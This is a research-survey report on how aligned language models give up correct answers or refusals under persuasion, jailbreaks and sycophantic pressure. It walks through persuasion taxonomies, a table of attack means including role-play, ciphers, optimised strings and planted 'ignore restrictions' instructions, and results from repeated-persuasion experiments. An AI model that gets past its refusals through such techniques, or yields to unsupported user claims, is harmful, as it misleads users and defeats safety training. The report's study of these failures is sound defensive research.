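# Robustness of Aligned Language Models to Persuasion and Jailbreaks Across Harmful Requests, Factual Questions, Medical Questions and Social Bias

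## Background: how models learn to answer, to refuse and to agree

An aligned language model is one that developers have trained on large amounts of text and then trained further to be helpful and truthful and to refuse harmful requests. Even after this training, the model sometimes abandons a correct answer or a justified refusal when users argue, insist, cite their credentials or ask again. Its robustness is its ability to keep to the answer or refusal under such pressure.

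Suppose a user asks such a model for help building a bomb, and the model refuses. The user then recasts the request as material for realistic fiction, and the model complies. In a second conversation, a user asks a multiple-choice question about a treatment, and the model picks the right option. The user replies that, as an experienced physician, they are confident of a different option, and the model switches to it. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) open *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* with a similar pair of examples, one with a harmful request and one with a factual question where the user sways the model's answer. They observe that the model responds properly to the direct question in both cases.

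It is an open question whether these failures are one weakness or several. If a single tendency to give way causes both, developers can learn something about how a model handles harmful requests by testing it on medical questions, and training against one failure should help with the other. If the causes are separate, a model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb can still be talked into endorsing a wrong drug dose, and developers have to test and train for each. The same question arises for plain facts and for judgements about whether a statement is hateful. Researchers have mostly studied these failures separately.

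### Tokens, probabilities and confidence

A chat model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network takes in all the text so far, including the user's messages and the unfinished reply, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software adds either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, then runs the network again. A user's objection or claim to expertise is part of the input, just as the question is, so it can shift the probabilities even if it carries no evidence.

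An answer of several tokens also has a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. If the first token of a two-token answer has probability 0.8 and the second, given the first, has probability 0.9, the answer has probability 0.72. The probabilities of all the answer options can add up to less than one, as *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) points out, because the model may write something else.

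Researchers use these probabilities as a measure of confidence partly because they are convenient. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, note that they are available while the model generates its answer and already lie between 0 and 1. The probabilities are also useful because they can change when the written answer does not. Suppose that a model always writes the most probable token, and that "yes" has probability 0.95 before a user objects and 0.55 afterwards. The model writes "yes" both times, even though the objection has made "yes" much less probable.

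Confidence in this sense differs from the chance of being right. Neither pretraining (the first phase, in which the model learns to predict the next token) nor later training on human preferences requires the probability of an answer to match how often such answers are correct. A model is calibrated when the two match, so that 80% of the answers it gives with probability 0.8 are right. Training on human feedback can worsen calibration, so *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) examines having the model state its confidence in words instead. Ma and colleagues describe a further problem in models that write out their reasoning first. Once the reasoning has reached a wrong result, the model can assign a probability close to 1 to the token that reports it. Token probability is safest as a relative measure, for comparing the same model on the same question with and without pressure.

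### Training on human preferences

Pretraining produces a model that continues text plausibly, but a plausible continuation of a question may not be an answer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out to correct this mismatch by turning OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. Post-training is what developers do to a model after pretraining to correct the mismatch.

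Fine-tuning means continuing to train a model on a smaller, chosen set of examples so that its behaviour shifts towards them. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a request with a reply worth imitating, and training makes the model more likely to give that reply.

Ouyang and colleagues began training InstructGPT with supervised fine-tuning. They hired 40 contractors to write example replies and fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such replies. The contractors then ranked alternative replies to the same prompt. The researchers used these rankings, which covered some 33,000 prompts, to train a reward model, a second network that gives a reply a single score predicting how much a rater would like it. In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote replies, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring replies more probable. The whole procedure is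 called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The researchers cautioned that it aligns a model with the stated preferences of a particular group of people, mostly their own contractors, rather than with human values in general. Developers still use this kind of preference data. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists it among the text for reinforcement learning.

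The Bradley–Terry model is the common rule for connecting a reward model's scores to raters' choices. It uses only the difference between two replies' scores. If one reply leads by d, a rater prefers it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), which is 50% for equal scores and about 73% for a one-point lead. During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point because the reward model is accurate only for replies like those it has learned from (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*).

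Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the model on pairs of replies to the same request, one better and one worse. It raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

Models learn to refuse from the same kind of comparison. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two separate collections of preferences. For one, crowdworkers chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the other, they wrote prompts meant to draw out harmful behaviour and compared the replies for harmlessness. The two aims often conflict. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives an example in which a user asks how to become a serial killer. One reply gives a well-organised answer, and the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. A rater should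 rank the answer higher for helpfulness and the refusal higher for harmlessness. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) finds the same conflict inside a reward model that has to learn both aims at once.

Helpfulness training alone does not produce a model that refuses reliably. *Constitutional AI* (2022) starts with assistants trained only for helpfulness, then trains them for harmlessness using feedback from an AI system instead of human harmlessness labels. Developers also keep helpful-only versions for testing. Anthropic's July 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 5, for example, distinguish a "helpful-only" version from the fully trained model. On this view, refusal is a learned behavior in a model that can still answer harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an attempt to bypass that behavior.

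The 2022 helpful-and-harmless work had no separate dataset for honesty, which was treated as part of helpfulness. The developers expected that methods other than pure human feedback might teach honesty better. Models trained this way therefore learned to refuse harmful requests and to stand by correct facts from different data. This gives some reason to expect that a model could do one reliably but not the other, though later training recipes may differ.

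### How the same training can reward agreement

People who compare replies may favour the one that agrees with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, investigated whether human preference judgements encourage models to agree with users. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when such judgements would have this effect.

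Their analysis concerns prompts that convey a false belief, to which a reply can either agree or correct the user. Write π₀(y | x) for the probability of reply y to prompt x before reinforcement learning, and r(x, y) for the reward. If training reaches its exact optimum, the new probability is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where β measures how hard training presses towards reward and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Each reply keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score.

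Suppose 20% of a model's replies agree with the false belief at the start, and every agreeing reply scores one point above every correction, the lead that results when raters prefer agreement 73% of the time. The share of agreeing replies then rises to about 40% at β = 1 and to about 65% at β = 2. If corrections scored one point higher instead, the share would fall to about 8% at β = 1. With the original one-point lead for agreement and β = 1, a starting share of only 1% would rise to just under 3%.

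Real scores vary from reply to reply. Shapira and colleagues show that when β is small, the direction of change depends on whether agreeing replies score higher on average than corrections. When β is large, a few agreeing replies with very high scores can determine the direction. Even if raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, a rare but very strong preference for a correction can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement.

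The reason raters would lean towards agreement is less certain. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a reply that is supportive or spares the user embarrassment may feel better, even to a rater who does not share the user's belief. A rater who shares the user's mistaken belief will take a correction for an error. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies. Their mathematics assumes unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation, so it establishes a mechanism, but its strength in any actual model still has to be measured.

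Researchers disagree about whether deference to users begins in preference training or earlier, in pretraining. Pretraining is a plausible source because an expert's statement in ordinary text is often good evidence of the right answer. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) suggest that the dispute combines two behaviours that may have different origins: following a claim that appears in the prompt beside the question, and abandoning an answer when the user objects.

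### Jailbreak, sycophancy and domain

A jailbreak is an input designed to make an aligned model do something it would refuse if asked plainly. Persuasion is one of several ways to do this. Users usually interact with the model as part of a larger system. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's protection against cyber abuse as layered, with refusals from post-training, system-level classifiers and offline detection. An input that gets past the model's refusal may therefore still fail against the product, and when the product blocks an input, the result reveals little about the model itself.

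Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy, whether or not the user intends an attack. A student who sincerely misremembers a date can trigger it. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) objects that the word's ordinary sense, calculated flattery for personal gain, presupposes a motive, which the definition above does not require. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that researchers have applied the term to agreement with false claims, endorsement of a user's conduct in a personal quarrel, support for the user's politics and failure to question how the user frames a request for advice. Of these, only agreement with false claims can be scored against a factual answer key.

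A model that changes its answer is not necessarily sycophantic, because it should change a wrong answer when the user is right. An objection from a physician may also deserve some weight. Sharma and colleagues describe the question of when a model should defer as nuanced. The model fails when it abandons a correct answer in response to an assertion that gives no adequate reason to do so.

A domain is an area of use with its own kind of question and its own standard for a good response. This report covers four: harmful requests, factual questions, medical questions and judgements about social bias. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025), a test of how far models yield to false claims of expertise, uses "domain" more narrowly, for 13 school and professional subjects such as law, philosophy and elementary mathematics. Most of those would count as factual questions in this report.

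### What a yes/no or multiple-choice question can show

Much of the evidence on persuasion comes from questions with a fixed set of answers. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) ask models yes/no questions in three domains (general facts, medical research and hate speech). They treat each reply as the model's stated belief, without claiming that it reflects an internal one. This format makes reversals unmistakable and lets researchers count them in the same way across thousands of questions and several models.

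A fixed set of options also makes the model's probabilities easy to read. Yao and colleagues label each option with a letter and compare the probabilities the model gives the letters when the answer is due, once with the question alone and once with a user's claim placed before the question. They define firmness as the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the model's own answer and that of the option the claim names. If the right option has probability 0.90 and the named wrong one 0.06, firmness is about 2.7. If the claim changes these probabilities to 0.55 and 0.42, firmness falls to about 0.3. The answer stays the same, but a slightly stronger push would have changed it. Two models that change their answers equally often may therefore differ in how firmly they held them or in how strongly the claim moved them, which matters when choosing a measure.

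Such a test requires one word or one letter, even from a model that would normally hedge, ask for the patient's history or set out the evidence on both sides. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a graded scale could catch smaller shifts than a yes/no answer does. In their hate-speech questions, strong initial confidence reflects a clear stance rather than an objectively settled truth, so a reversal is harder to call an error than one about a drug trial.

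Harmful requests fit the multiple-choice format worst. A reply about explosives is dangerous because of what its text contains, which an option letter cannot capture. A person or another model has to read the reply and decide whether it grants the request. Yao and colleagues say they keep to multiple choice because a second model adds its own errors to the measurement. Scores for resisting harmful requests and for keeping correct answers therefore usually come from different kinds of tests, even when they describe the same model.

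## How persuasive attacks relate to other attacks

A jailbreak is an attempt to overcome a model's refusal by any technique. Persuasion is one such technique, but people can also use it to make a model abandon a correct fact or change its judgement about hateful speech. A user who invents an expert's approval to obtain instructions for a weapon is attempting a jailbreak through persuasion. Writing the same request in a cipher is also a jailbreak attempt, but it doesn't use persuasion. Inventing an expert to make a model give up a correct date is persuasion but not a jailbreak, since there is no refusal to overcome.

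### Means and targets

One way to tell these attacks apart is by the means they use. Persuasive attacks use argument and social cues, such as evidence, claimed authority, emotion or insistence. Role-play gives the model a character to act or a story to write. Disguise changes the form of a request so that the model still understands it but is less likely to refuse. An optimised string is a sequence of characters that a program finds by testing many candidates on a model, and it often looks like gibberish. Planted instructions sit in a web page or document that the model reads while working for someone other than the attacker.

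The second axis is the target, which can be a refusal, a factual answer or a value judgement. The table gives an invented example for each combination.

| Means | Refusal | Factual answer | Value judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument and social cues | A user cites an expert's approval for a harmful request | A user claims expertise and insists on a wrong date | A user appeals to shared values to defend a hateful post |
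| Role-play | A user sets a harmful request in a story | A user asks the model to play someone who believes a falsehood | A user asks the model to play a bigoted moderator |
| Disguise | A user writes a harmful request in a cipher | A user hides a false premise in a long calculation | A user misspells a slur so that the model misses it |
| Optimised string | A computed string makes the model begin by agreeing | A computed string makes a wrong option more probable | A computed string reverses a hate-speech label |
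| Planted instructions | A web page contains an order to ignore restrictions | A document contains an order to give a wrong figure | A document contains an order to approve hateful posts |

Success is harder to define in some of these cells. For example, a model that states a falsehood in character may still give the right answer outside the story, so its factual answer has not necessarily changed.

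The US standards agency NIST (2025) makes a similar separation in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. It sorts attacks on generative models first by goal: disrupting the service, making the model produce wrong output, extracting private information or enabling misuse. It then sorts them by the access the attacker needs. The same technique can appear under several goals. NIST defines a jailbreak by its goal, as a direct prompting attack intended to circumvent restrictions on a model's output.

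NIST's list of techniques for enabling misuse includes optimised strings, role-play, ciphers and requests in less common languages, but it has no entry for persuasion. The nearest category is "competing objectives", which covers attacks that set a learned behaviour, such as following instructions, against the model's safety training. A persuasive request for harmful content fits here because it gives the model an apparent reason to help. Ciphers belong to "mismatched generalisation", which covers inputs that the model can understand but that its safety training did not cover.

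Other researchers use "jailbreak" more broadly. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) defines jailbreaking as manipulating a model into misalignment, including biased output and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). In its experiment, 48 master's students attacked an Italian language model in nine tasks, which included drawing out gender bias, ethnic bias, hallucinations and harmful information. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on persuasion and AI, also places studies of talking models into misinformation under "jailbreaking". Yet Celebi and colleagues, who press models with false claims of expertise, call their test a sycophancy benchmark. An experiment in which a user argues a model out of a correct fact can therefore be labelled persuasion, jailbreaking or sycophancy.

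### Lists of persuasion techniques

Much of the later work draws on a list of 40 persuasion techniques that Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) compiled in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*. The techniques come from research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing, and are grouped into 13 broad strategies. Zeng, Lin and colleagues argued that earlier attacks treated models either as algorithms, using computed strings to break them, or as instruction followers, using role-play to steer them. They proposed treating models as communicators that respond to social influence. Their persuasive rewrites of harmful requests overcame refusals more often than the algorithmic attacks they compared them with, though the chat models they tested are now several generations old.

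Zeng and colleagues' list of persuasion techniques includes logical appeals, expert endorsement, social proof (pointing to what most people do), flattery, favours, emotional appeals, framing and time pressure. They class 31 techniques as ethical and nine, including threats, false promises and rumours, as unethical. The classification depends on whether a technique has negative effects on the recipient, regardless of the request's purpose, so a calm, well-reasoned argument for releasing weapon instructions uses an "ethical" technique.

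The categories also describe the form of an appeal more than its truth. An evidence-based appeal for a wrong answer has to rely on invented or misleadingly selected evidence, so it overlaps with the separate entry for false information. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) expands the list to 42 techniques and replaces the ethical division with one between 31 aligned techniques and 11 misaligned ones, which coerce or distort.

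One of its additions, authority impersonation, matters for chat models because users can claim authority for themselves, as the physician in the opening example did. The original entries for expert and authority endorsement cover only citing someone else.

In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) adapted six techniques that Zeng and colleagues had used on harmful requests: evidence, logic, expert endorsement, authority endorsement, positive emotion and negative emotion. They applied these to 2,246 multiple-choice questions with fixed answers, covering professional knowledge and safety. Each safety question has one safe option, so the appeals target the model's judgement about what is safe. A model that picks an unsafe option has judged badly but has not written harmful instructions, so these results belong in a different column of the table from those of Zeng and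 colleagues.

*Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) also uses the list, but to label the persuasion techniques that models use on users in 6,000 simulated conversations.

Giarrusso and colleagues needed categories that would help people and software recognise jailbreaks. They made persuasion one of seven families, alongside impersonation and fiction, privilege escalation, cognitive overload, obfuscation, goal conflict and data poisoning. They condensed the 2024 list into categories within the persuasion family and added material from other studies, which gave six:

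- logic, evidence and numbers
- authority and social norms
- emotion, reciprocity and commitment
- repetition of an instruction
- urgency and scarcity
- manipulation and coercion

The boundaries between the families of attack are partly a matter of choice. Giarrusso and colleagues classify a false claim to be an administrator as privilege escalation, and a false claim that a request is for academic research as impersonation and fiction. Another researcher could reasonably call both persuasion, since they are claims about who is asking or why. Attackers can also combine families. The 1,364 conversations from the student exercise contain an average of about three adversarial prompts each, and the researchers labelled them in a way that records combinations. When a conversation that combines role-play with flattery succeeds, it is hard to attribute the success to either technique alone.

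Huang and colleagues organise persuasion by the source, message, channel and receiver of a communication, a scheme from 1960s communication research. They start with four kinds of appeal (repetition, logic, credibility and emotion) and modify each in six ways, none of which varies the channel. Two modifications present the source as a member of the same group or as a supervisor. In another two, GPT-4o rewrites the message to be more polite or to include statistics. The last two describe the receiver to the model as having, for example, low self-esteem or little confirmation bias.

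The receiver conditions are the least like ordinary persuasion. They assign the model a character, which makes them closer to role-play on the first axis. The paper presents them as experimental conditions and does not claim that a model has self-esteem. Huang and colleagues set them in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an application's developer usually writes, so most users of a finished product could not apply them. Averaging them with the source and message conditions mixes what a user can do with how a developer has configured the model.

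No taxonomy of persuasion techniques has become standard. Bozdag and colleagues find that existing taxonomies remain tied to the settings researchers made them for. They also note that it is unknown whether the techniques influence models in the same way they influence people.

### Hard cases

Definitions of human persuasion only partly fit these attacks. Bozdag and colleagues cite a widely used definition by the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe, who describes persuasion as a successful, intentional effort to influence someone's mental state through communication while that person remains free to choose. A robustness test must also count failed efforts, or its success rate would always be 100%. It also measures stated beliefs rather than mental states.

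Bare repetition of a false claim is a borderline case because it contains no argument. Zeng and colleagues do not list it, Giarrusso and colleagues give it its own category, and Huang and colleagues count it among their four basic appeals. Tan and colleagues use it as a baseline. Their messages assert an answer and then add an appeal, which is left empty in the repetition condition. It makes sense to class repetition as persuasion because people use insistence to pressure one another, and because the message's aim is plain. This classification does not settle how the effect of repetition compares with that of elaborate appeals, which has to be measured.

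A sincere but mistaken user may send exactly the same words as an attacker, so a test that uses scripted objections measures how a model would treat both. Zeng and colleagues write that users may try to persuade models "whether intentionally or unconsciously". The model's error is the same in either case and can do the same damage. The user's intent matters more to a developer deciding how to respond, since banning an account may stop an attacker but would not help someone who is sincerely mistaken.

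In another case, a model searches a collection of documents before answering, and one of the documents contains a false statement. If the document's writer made an honest mistake, there is no attacker. NIST calls the deliberate version knowledge base poisoning and classifies it as indirect prompt injection, an attack through material that the model reads. A third party carries out the attack, and the user is often the victim. Some planted documents contain commands, which are not persuasion. Others contain only a false claim with plausible support, which influences the model by argument, in much the same way as a user's false evidence would.

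*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) reports that models revise their answers in response to claims attributed to external sources, and do so more when the claims appear better supported. Some of this is desirable, because developers connect models to documents so that the documents will change the models' answers.

A request for false health advice can test both whether a model refuses and whether it answers factual questions correctly. For example, an aligned model should refuse to write an article claiming that herbal tea can replace insulin, and should answer "no" when a user asks whether the claim is true. A user may talk the model into writing the article without changing its answer to the question. *Pander Score* (2026), a measure of how far models defer to users' beliefs, treats requests for answers separately from instructions to do something,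 because following an instruction can look like deference. Researchers can distinguish deference from following an instruction by asking the factual question on its own. An attacker could also first persuade the model that the tea can replace insulin. The model would then have less reason to refuse, because the article would look like sound advice.

Persuasive attacks use techniques that can also correct a model's mistakes. Tan and colleagues give a model misleading appeals when its first answer is right and corrective appeals when it is wrong. An expert endorsement can therefore mislead the model or help it, depending on which answer it supports. A model that accepts a correct answer because of an appeal to fear has improved its answer, but for a poor reason, since the same appeal might have moved it to a wrong one.

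Users can also be right to challenge a refusal. If a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, the user may explain the real purpose, and the model should then help. But the model usually cannot check the explanation, and an attacker can give the same one. With a false correction about a date, the model can at least compare the claim with what it learned in training.

### Where persuasion and sycophancy meet

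A persuasive attack differs from sycophancy because an attacker deliberately tries to move the model away from a correct answer or a justified refusal. Sycophancy can occur without an attacker.

Persuasion tests usually compare a model's answers before and after an appeal, while sycophancy tests usually measure how far the model sides with the user. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces a popular definition of sycophancy to Sharma and colleagues, who define it as giving responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) does not require a factual error. It requires that the response follow a cue from the user, such as a belief or preference, and that this accommodation displace the model's independent judgement, so warmth or agreement alone is not enough. This definition covers value judgements that have no answer key, but someone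 then has to decide what the model's independent judgement would have been.

Sycophancy tests and persuasion tests overlap in practice. According to Celebi and colleagues, the sycophancy tasks that Sharma and colleagues used include some that check whether a model revises its answer when challenged, which is also the basic design of a misleading-persuasion test. Tan and colleagues' repetition condition contains only a user's assertion, so it could serve unchanged as a sycophancy test.

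It is more practical to distinguish these attacks by how much apparent evidence they contain than by intent, which a model cannot observe. *Pander Score* tries to remove evidence from its prompts. It uses claims about which a user is unlikely to have information that the model lacks, avoids introducing evidence when generating the prompts, and filters out any prompt that still contains some. Persuasion tests add statistics, reasons and endorsements. A model that gives way without apparent evidence is responding to the user's view alone, while one that gives way only when such evidence is added may be resistant to users' opinions but poor at judging evidence.

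Even this distinction is incomplete, because an opinion can be evidence. *BASIL* (2025) points out that a prompt meant to induce sycophancy may introduce valid evidence, which makes changing the answer rational. In that case, counting changed answers overstates sycophancy. Counting only changes from right to wrong avoids some of that error, but it requires a known right answer and misses changes in the model's uncertainty.

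Shapira, Cheng and Orgad conclude that factual sycophancy arises when a model gives a user's assertion more weight than its evidence warrants, and they question whether it is mainly about pleasing the user. In their experiments, models still deferred when no user's approval was at stake. The internal components that supported this deference were also important when models updated their answers on other information. If so, persuasion and factual sycophancy rely on the same process, and training a model to ignore users' claims could also make it worse at accepting good information. This explanation applies less easily to flattery, because a model that praises a bad poem may not have received any factual claim to overweight.

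## What counts as a changed belief, and how robustness is measured

A flip is a change from a right answer to a wrong one after a persuasive message. Persuasion tests treat every flip as a failure, and the argument for doing so has three premises:

1. The model's first answer was right.
2. The message contained no real evidence against it.
3. The new answer expresses a changed belief.

When a model switches from a right answer to a wrong one after reading a message, it has given up a true belief for no good reason only if it believed the first answer, the message provided no real evidence, and it believes the second answer. The first answer can be a lucky guess, and the model can write the second simply because a user asked for it.

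### Right answers and lucky guesses

A model that drops a guess when someone claims expertise has not abandoned anything it had learned, but an answer key cannot show which right answers were guesses. Celebi and colleagues found that the smallest of their 22 models, Qwen 2.5-1.5B, answered 44% of four-option questions correctly before any pressure. If it picked at random whenever it hadn't learned the answer, it would need to have learned about 25% of the answers and guessed another 19% correctly to reach that score. More than four in ten of its right answers would then be guesses. This is only a rough estimate, because real models have partial knowledge.

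One remedy is to use only questions that a model answers confidently. Huang and colleagues kept the questions that GPT-4o answered with a probability of at least 95%. This removed 14% of their questions on general facts, 26% of those on medical research and 44% of those on hate speech. They put the remaining questions to six other models. The smallest has three billion parameters and may have been guessing on questions where GPT-4o was confident.

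Researchers can also ask the question a second time without any pressure. Some answers will change anyway, and those changes say nothing about persuasion.

### When testimony counts as evidence

A user's word is evidence if the user is more likely to say something when it is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule gives the weight it deserves. Write R for the case where the right answer is true, W for the case where the wrong one is, and T for the user's testimony:

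P(R | T) / P(W | T) = [P(R) / P(W)] × [P(T | R) / P(T | W)]

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1, and a physician then endorses the wrong one. If physicians endorse that answer 80% of the time when it is true and 4% of the time when it is false, the endorsement favours it by 20 to 1. The odds of the right answer become 9 to 20, a probability of 0.31, so the model should switch. If the odds had started at 99 to 1, they would become 99 to 20, a probability of 0.83, and the model should keep its answer. Switching is a mistake only in the second case, but if we measure robustness by counting changed answers, a switch counts the same in both.

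In their work on in-context updating, Shapira and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a change of answer by the support available to the model at the time. The model does not have the answer key, and credible evidence is sometimes misleading. By this standard, a model can be justified in accepting a false claim if it has good support, and can be unjustified in accepting a true claim if the only support is someone's word.

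This standard makes many persuasion tests harder to interpret, because their messages contain invented evidence. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o write the appeals, allowing it to make up facts and telling it to make the evidence as realistic as possible. The researchers know that a cited study does not exist, but the model under test can only judge whether it sounds plausible.

A model should also allow for the possibility that the user is lying. Suppose that half the people who claim to be physicians are the physicians described above, and the other half would assert the wrong answer whatever the truth. The model would then have a 90% chance of hearing the claim if the wrong answer were true and a 52% chance if it were false, so hearing it should raise the odds of the wrong answer by a factor of only 1.7. A model that started at 9 to 1 in favour of the right answer should still give it a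 probability of 0.84 and keep it. The right response depends on who is likely to be writing, and a medical service for verified doctors could reasonably want its model to defer more than a public chatbot would.

Repeating a claim adds little evidence, because the repetition is not independent of the first statement. Suppose a model gives the correct answer odds of 9 to 1, and a user's claim is evidence of 3 to 1 against it. The claim should lower the odds to 3 to 1, and they should stay about there however often the user repeats it. A model that treats each repetition as new evidence will reach even odds after the second message and favour the wrong answer after the third. That flip is an error, even though the first message deserved some weight.

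Models tend to follow better-supported claims, which suggests that they treat claims partly as evidence. Shapira and colleagues also tested four models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, by having the user and a more credible source back different wrong answers. When models changed their answer, they chose the source's answer more often than the user's. However, an unsupported claim had more effect when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, which is harder to explain as a response to evidence.

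*BASIL* uses a similar contrast between the user and a third party, and also checks a model's changes against Bayes' rule. Researchers ask the model how probable an outcome X is, and how probable some evidence E would be if X were true and if it were false. These numbers imply how probable X should be once the model learns E:

P\*(X | E) = P(E | X) · P(X) / [P(E | X) · P(X) + P(E | not X) · (1 − P(X))]

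If a model gives X a probability of 0.60, and E a probability of 0.50 when X is true and 0.25 when X is false, it should raise the probability of X to 0.75 on learning E. If it gives 0.90 when the user also favours X, that is 0.15 higher than its own probabilities imply. Part of that excess may be a fair response to the user's opinion, so *BASIL* also measures how much the probability changes when an unnamed third party holds the same opinion.

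The method needs no answer key, so researchers can use it for moral judgements and social norms. But it tests consistency rather than accuracy, so a model with badly mistaken probabilities could pass. Pressure from a user can even improve the score of a model that normally responds too weakly to evidence.

### Adopting a claim and complying with a request

A model adopts a claim when it presents the claim as its own answer to the question. It complies when it writes the claim because the user asked for it, or only within a framing the user supplied, such as a hypothetical scenario. A test that records only an option letter cannot distinguish adoption from compliance.

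A "changed belief" in these tests is at most a changed answer within one conversation. A persuasive message does not alter the model's weights, so the next conversation starts with the same model.

Some researchers would require more than a changed answer to say that a model's belief has changed. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) counts a belief as central to the extent that other beliefs and inferences depend on it, regardless of how certain the model is. For example, beliefs about navigation, time zones and astronomy depend on the shape of the Earth. A model that says the Earth is flat but still works out time zones as before has changed one answer and kept the beliefs that contradict it. In one of the paper's conversations, DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 resisted at first, then said the Earth was flat after the user made it a matter of personal trust. Follow-up questions about time zones could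 show how far such a change extends, but persuasion tests usually just repeat the original question.

Another possibility is that the model still favours the right answer but agrees with the user to please them. Evidence from Shapira and colleagues counts against this. They told models either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. Both prompts stated that the score depended only on factual correctness, and a separate check confirmed that the models could distinguish the two audiences. The user's false belief shifted answers by about the same amount in both conditions, although this does not show what the models represent internally.

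*BASIL* avoids the question of inner belief by treating stated probabilities as behavioural commitments. If a model's stated probability rises from 0.7 to 0.95 after a user gives an opinion without evidence, that counts as a fault whatever happens inside the model. This approach is reasonable for users who rely on the answer. Developers still have a reason to separate adoption from compliance, because a model that misreads claims as instructions needs different training from one that gives users' claims too much weight.

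### Repeated attempts on fifty facts

*Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion* (Cai, 2026) counted adoption and compliance separately. Cai suspected that tests within one long conversation overstate robustness, because a model that has refused once tends to stay consistent with its refusal. Every attempt therefore began a new conversation, in which the target had no memory of earlier ones.

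The test used 50 simple facts, such as a person's native language, each paired with a false answer. One model, DeepSeek-Chat, served as attacker, target and judge. The attacker made eight attempts on each fact and succeeded if the target gave the false answer at least once. Cai compared five attack methods. The simplest, which chose persuasion techniques at random and kept no record of what had failed, succeeded on 48 of the 50 facts (96%). The most elaborate, which diagnosed each refusal and then either refined its argument or started a new one, succeeded on 45 (90%).

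The judge then classified every successful attempt. It counted an answer as adoption if the target stated the falsehood as plain fact, and as compliance if the target attributed it to the request, a hypothetical or the supplied text. It labelled 84.7% of successes as adoption and 15.3% as compliance for the simplest method, compared with 78.6% and 21.4% for the most elaborate. Cai concludes that elaborate attacks more often produce mere compliance.

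The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The methods differ by only three facts in overall success. The adoption figures pool all successful attempts, so a fact that the model got wrong in all eight conversations counts eight times. Multiplying 84.7% by 96% would not give a valid estimate of how many facts the model came to accept, because one is a share of attempts and the other is a share of facts.

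Adoption is also hard to distinguish from compliance. In one of Cai's examples, the attacker argued that a specialist classification places Christian worship under Islam, and the target eventually answered accordingly. The judge labelled this adoption, while noting that the target had answered within the attacker's framing. One could equally say that the target accepted an unusual definition for the purpose of the question. The judge is the same model as the target, so it may share the target's weaknesses.

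The 96% figure is the rate of at least one success in eight attempts, so it is much higher than the success rate of a single attempt. If each attempt had an independent one-in-three chance of success, the attacker would succeed at least once in eight tries 96% of the time, since 1 − (2/3)⁸ = 0.96. The actual rate per attempt was probably higher than one in three, because the simplest method reached its final level quickly.

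All five methods wiped the target's memory, so the experiment does not measure how much a remembered refusal would have protected it. Cai also did not include a condition without pressure, which would have shown how often the model gives these false answers anyway. Cai acknowledges that the set of facts is small and skewed towards certain relations, such as locations, and that the results cover only one family of models.

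### The measures and their denominators

Let N be the number of questions and C the number that the model answers correctly before any persuasion. Misleading persuasion turns F of those right answers into wrong ones, and corrective persuasion turns K of the wrong answers into right ones. S is the number of questions on which the model gives the wrong answer that the user asserted, whatever it answered before. For harmful requests, M is the number of requests and G the number that the model complies with under attack.

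| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Initial accuracy | C / N | Share of questions right before pressure |
| Flip rate | F / C | Share of right answers lost |
| Misinformed rate | F / N | Lost answers as a share of all questions |
| Accuracy after pressure | (C − F) / N | Share of all questions still right |
| Follow rate | S / N | Share of all questions answered with the asserted error |
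| Receptiveness | K / (N − C) | Share of wrong answers corrected |
| Attack success rate | G / M | Share of harmful requests granted |

The misinformed rate equals initial accuracy multiplied by the flip rate, so a model with low initial accuracy cannot score badly on it. Huang and colleagues use this measure and define robustness as 100% minus the misinformed rate. A model that starts with 40% of answers right and loses all of them would have a robustness of 60%. One that starts with 95% right and loses half of them would have a robustness of only 52.5%, even though it kept far more of its correct answers.

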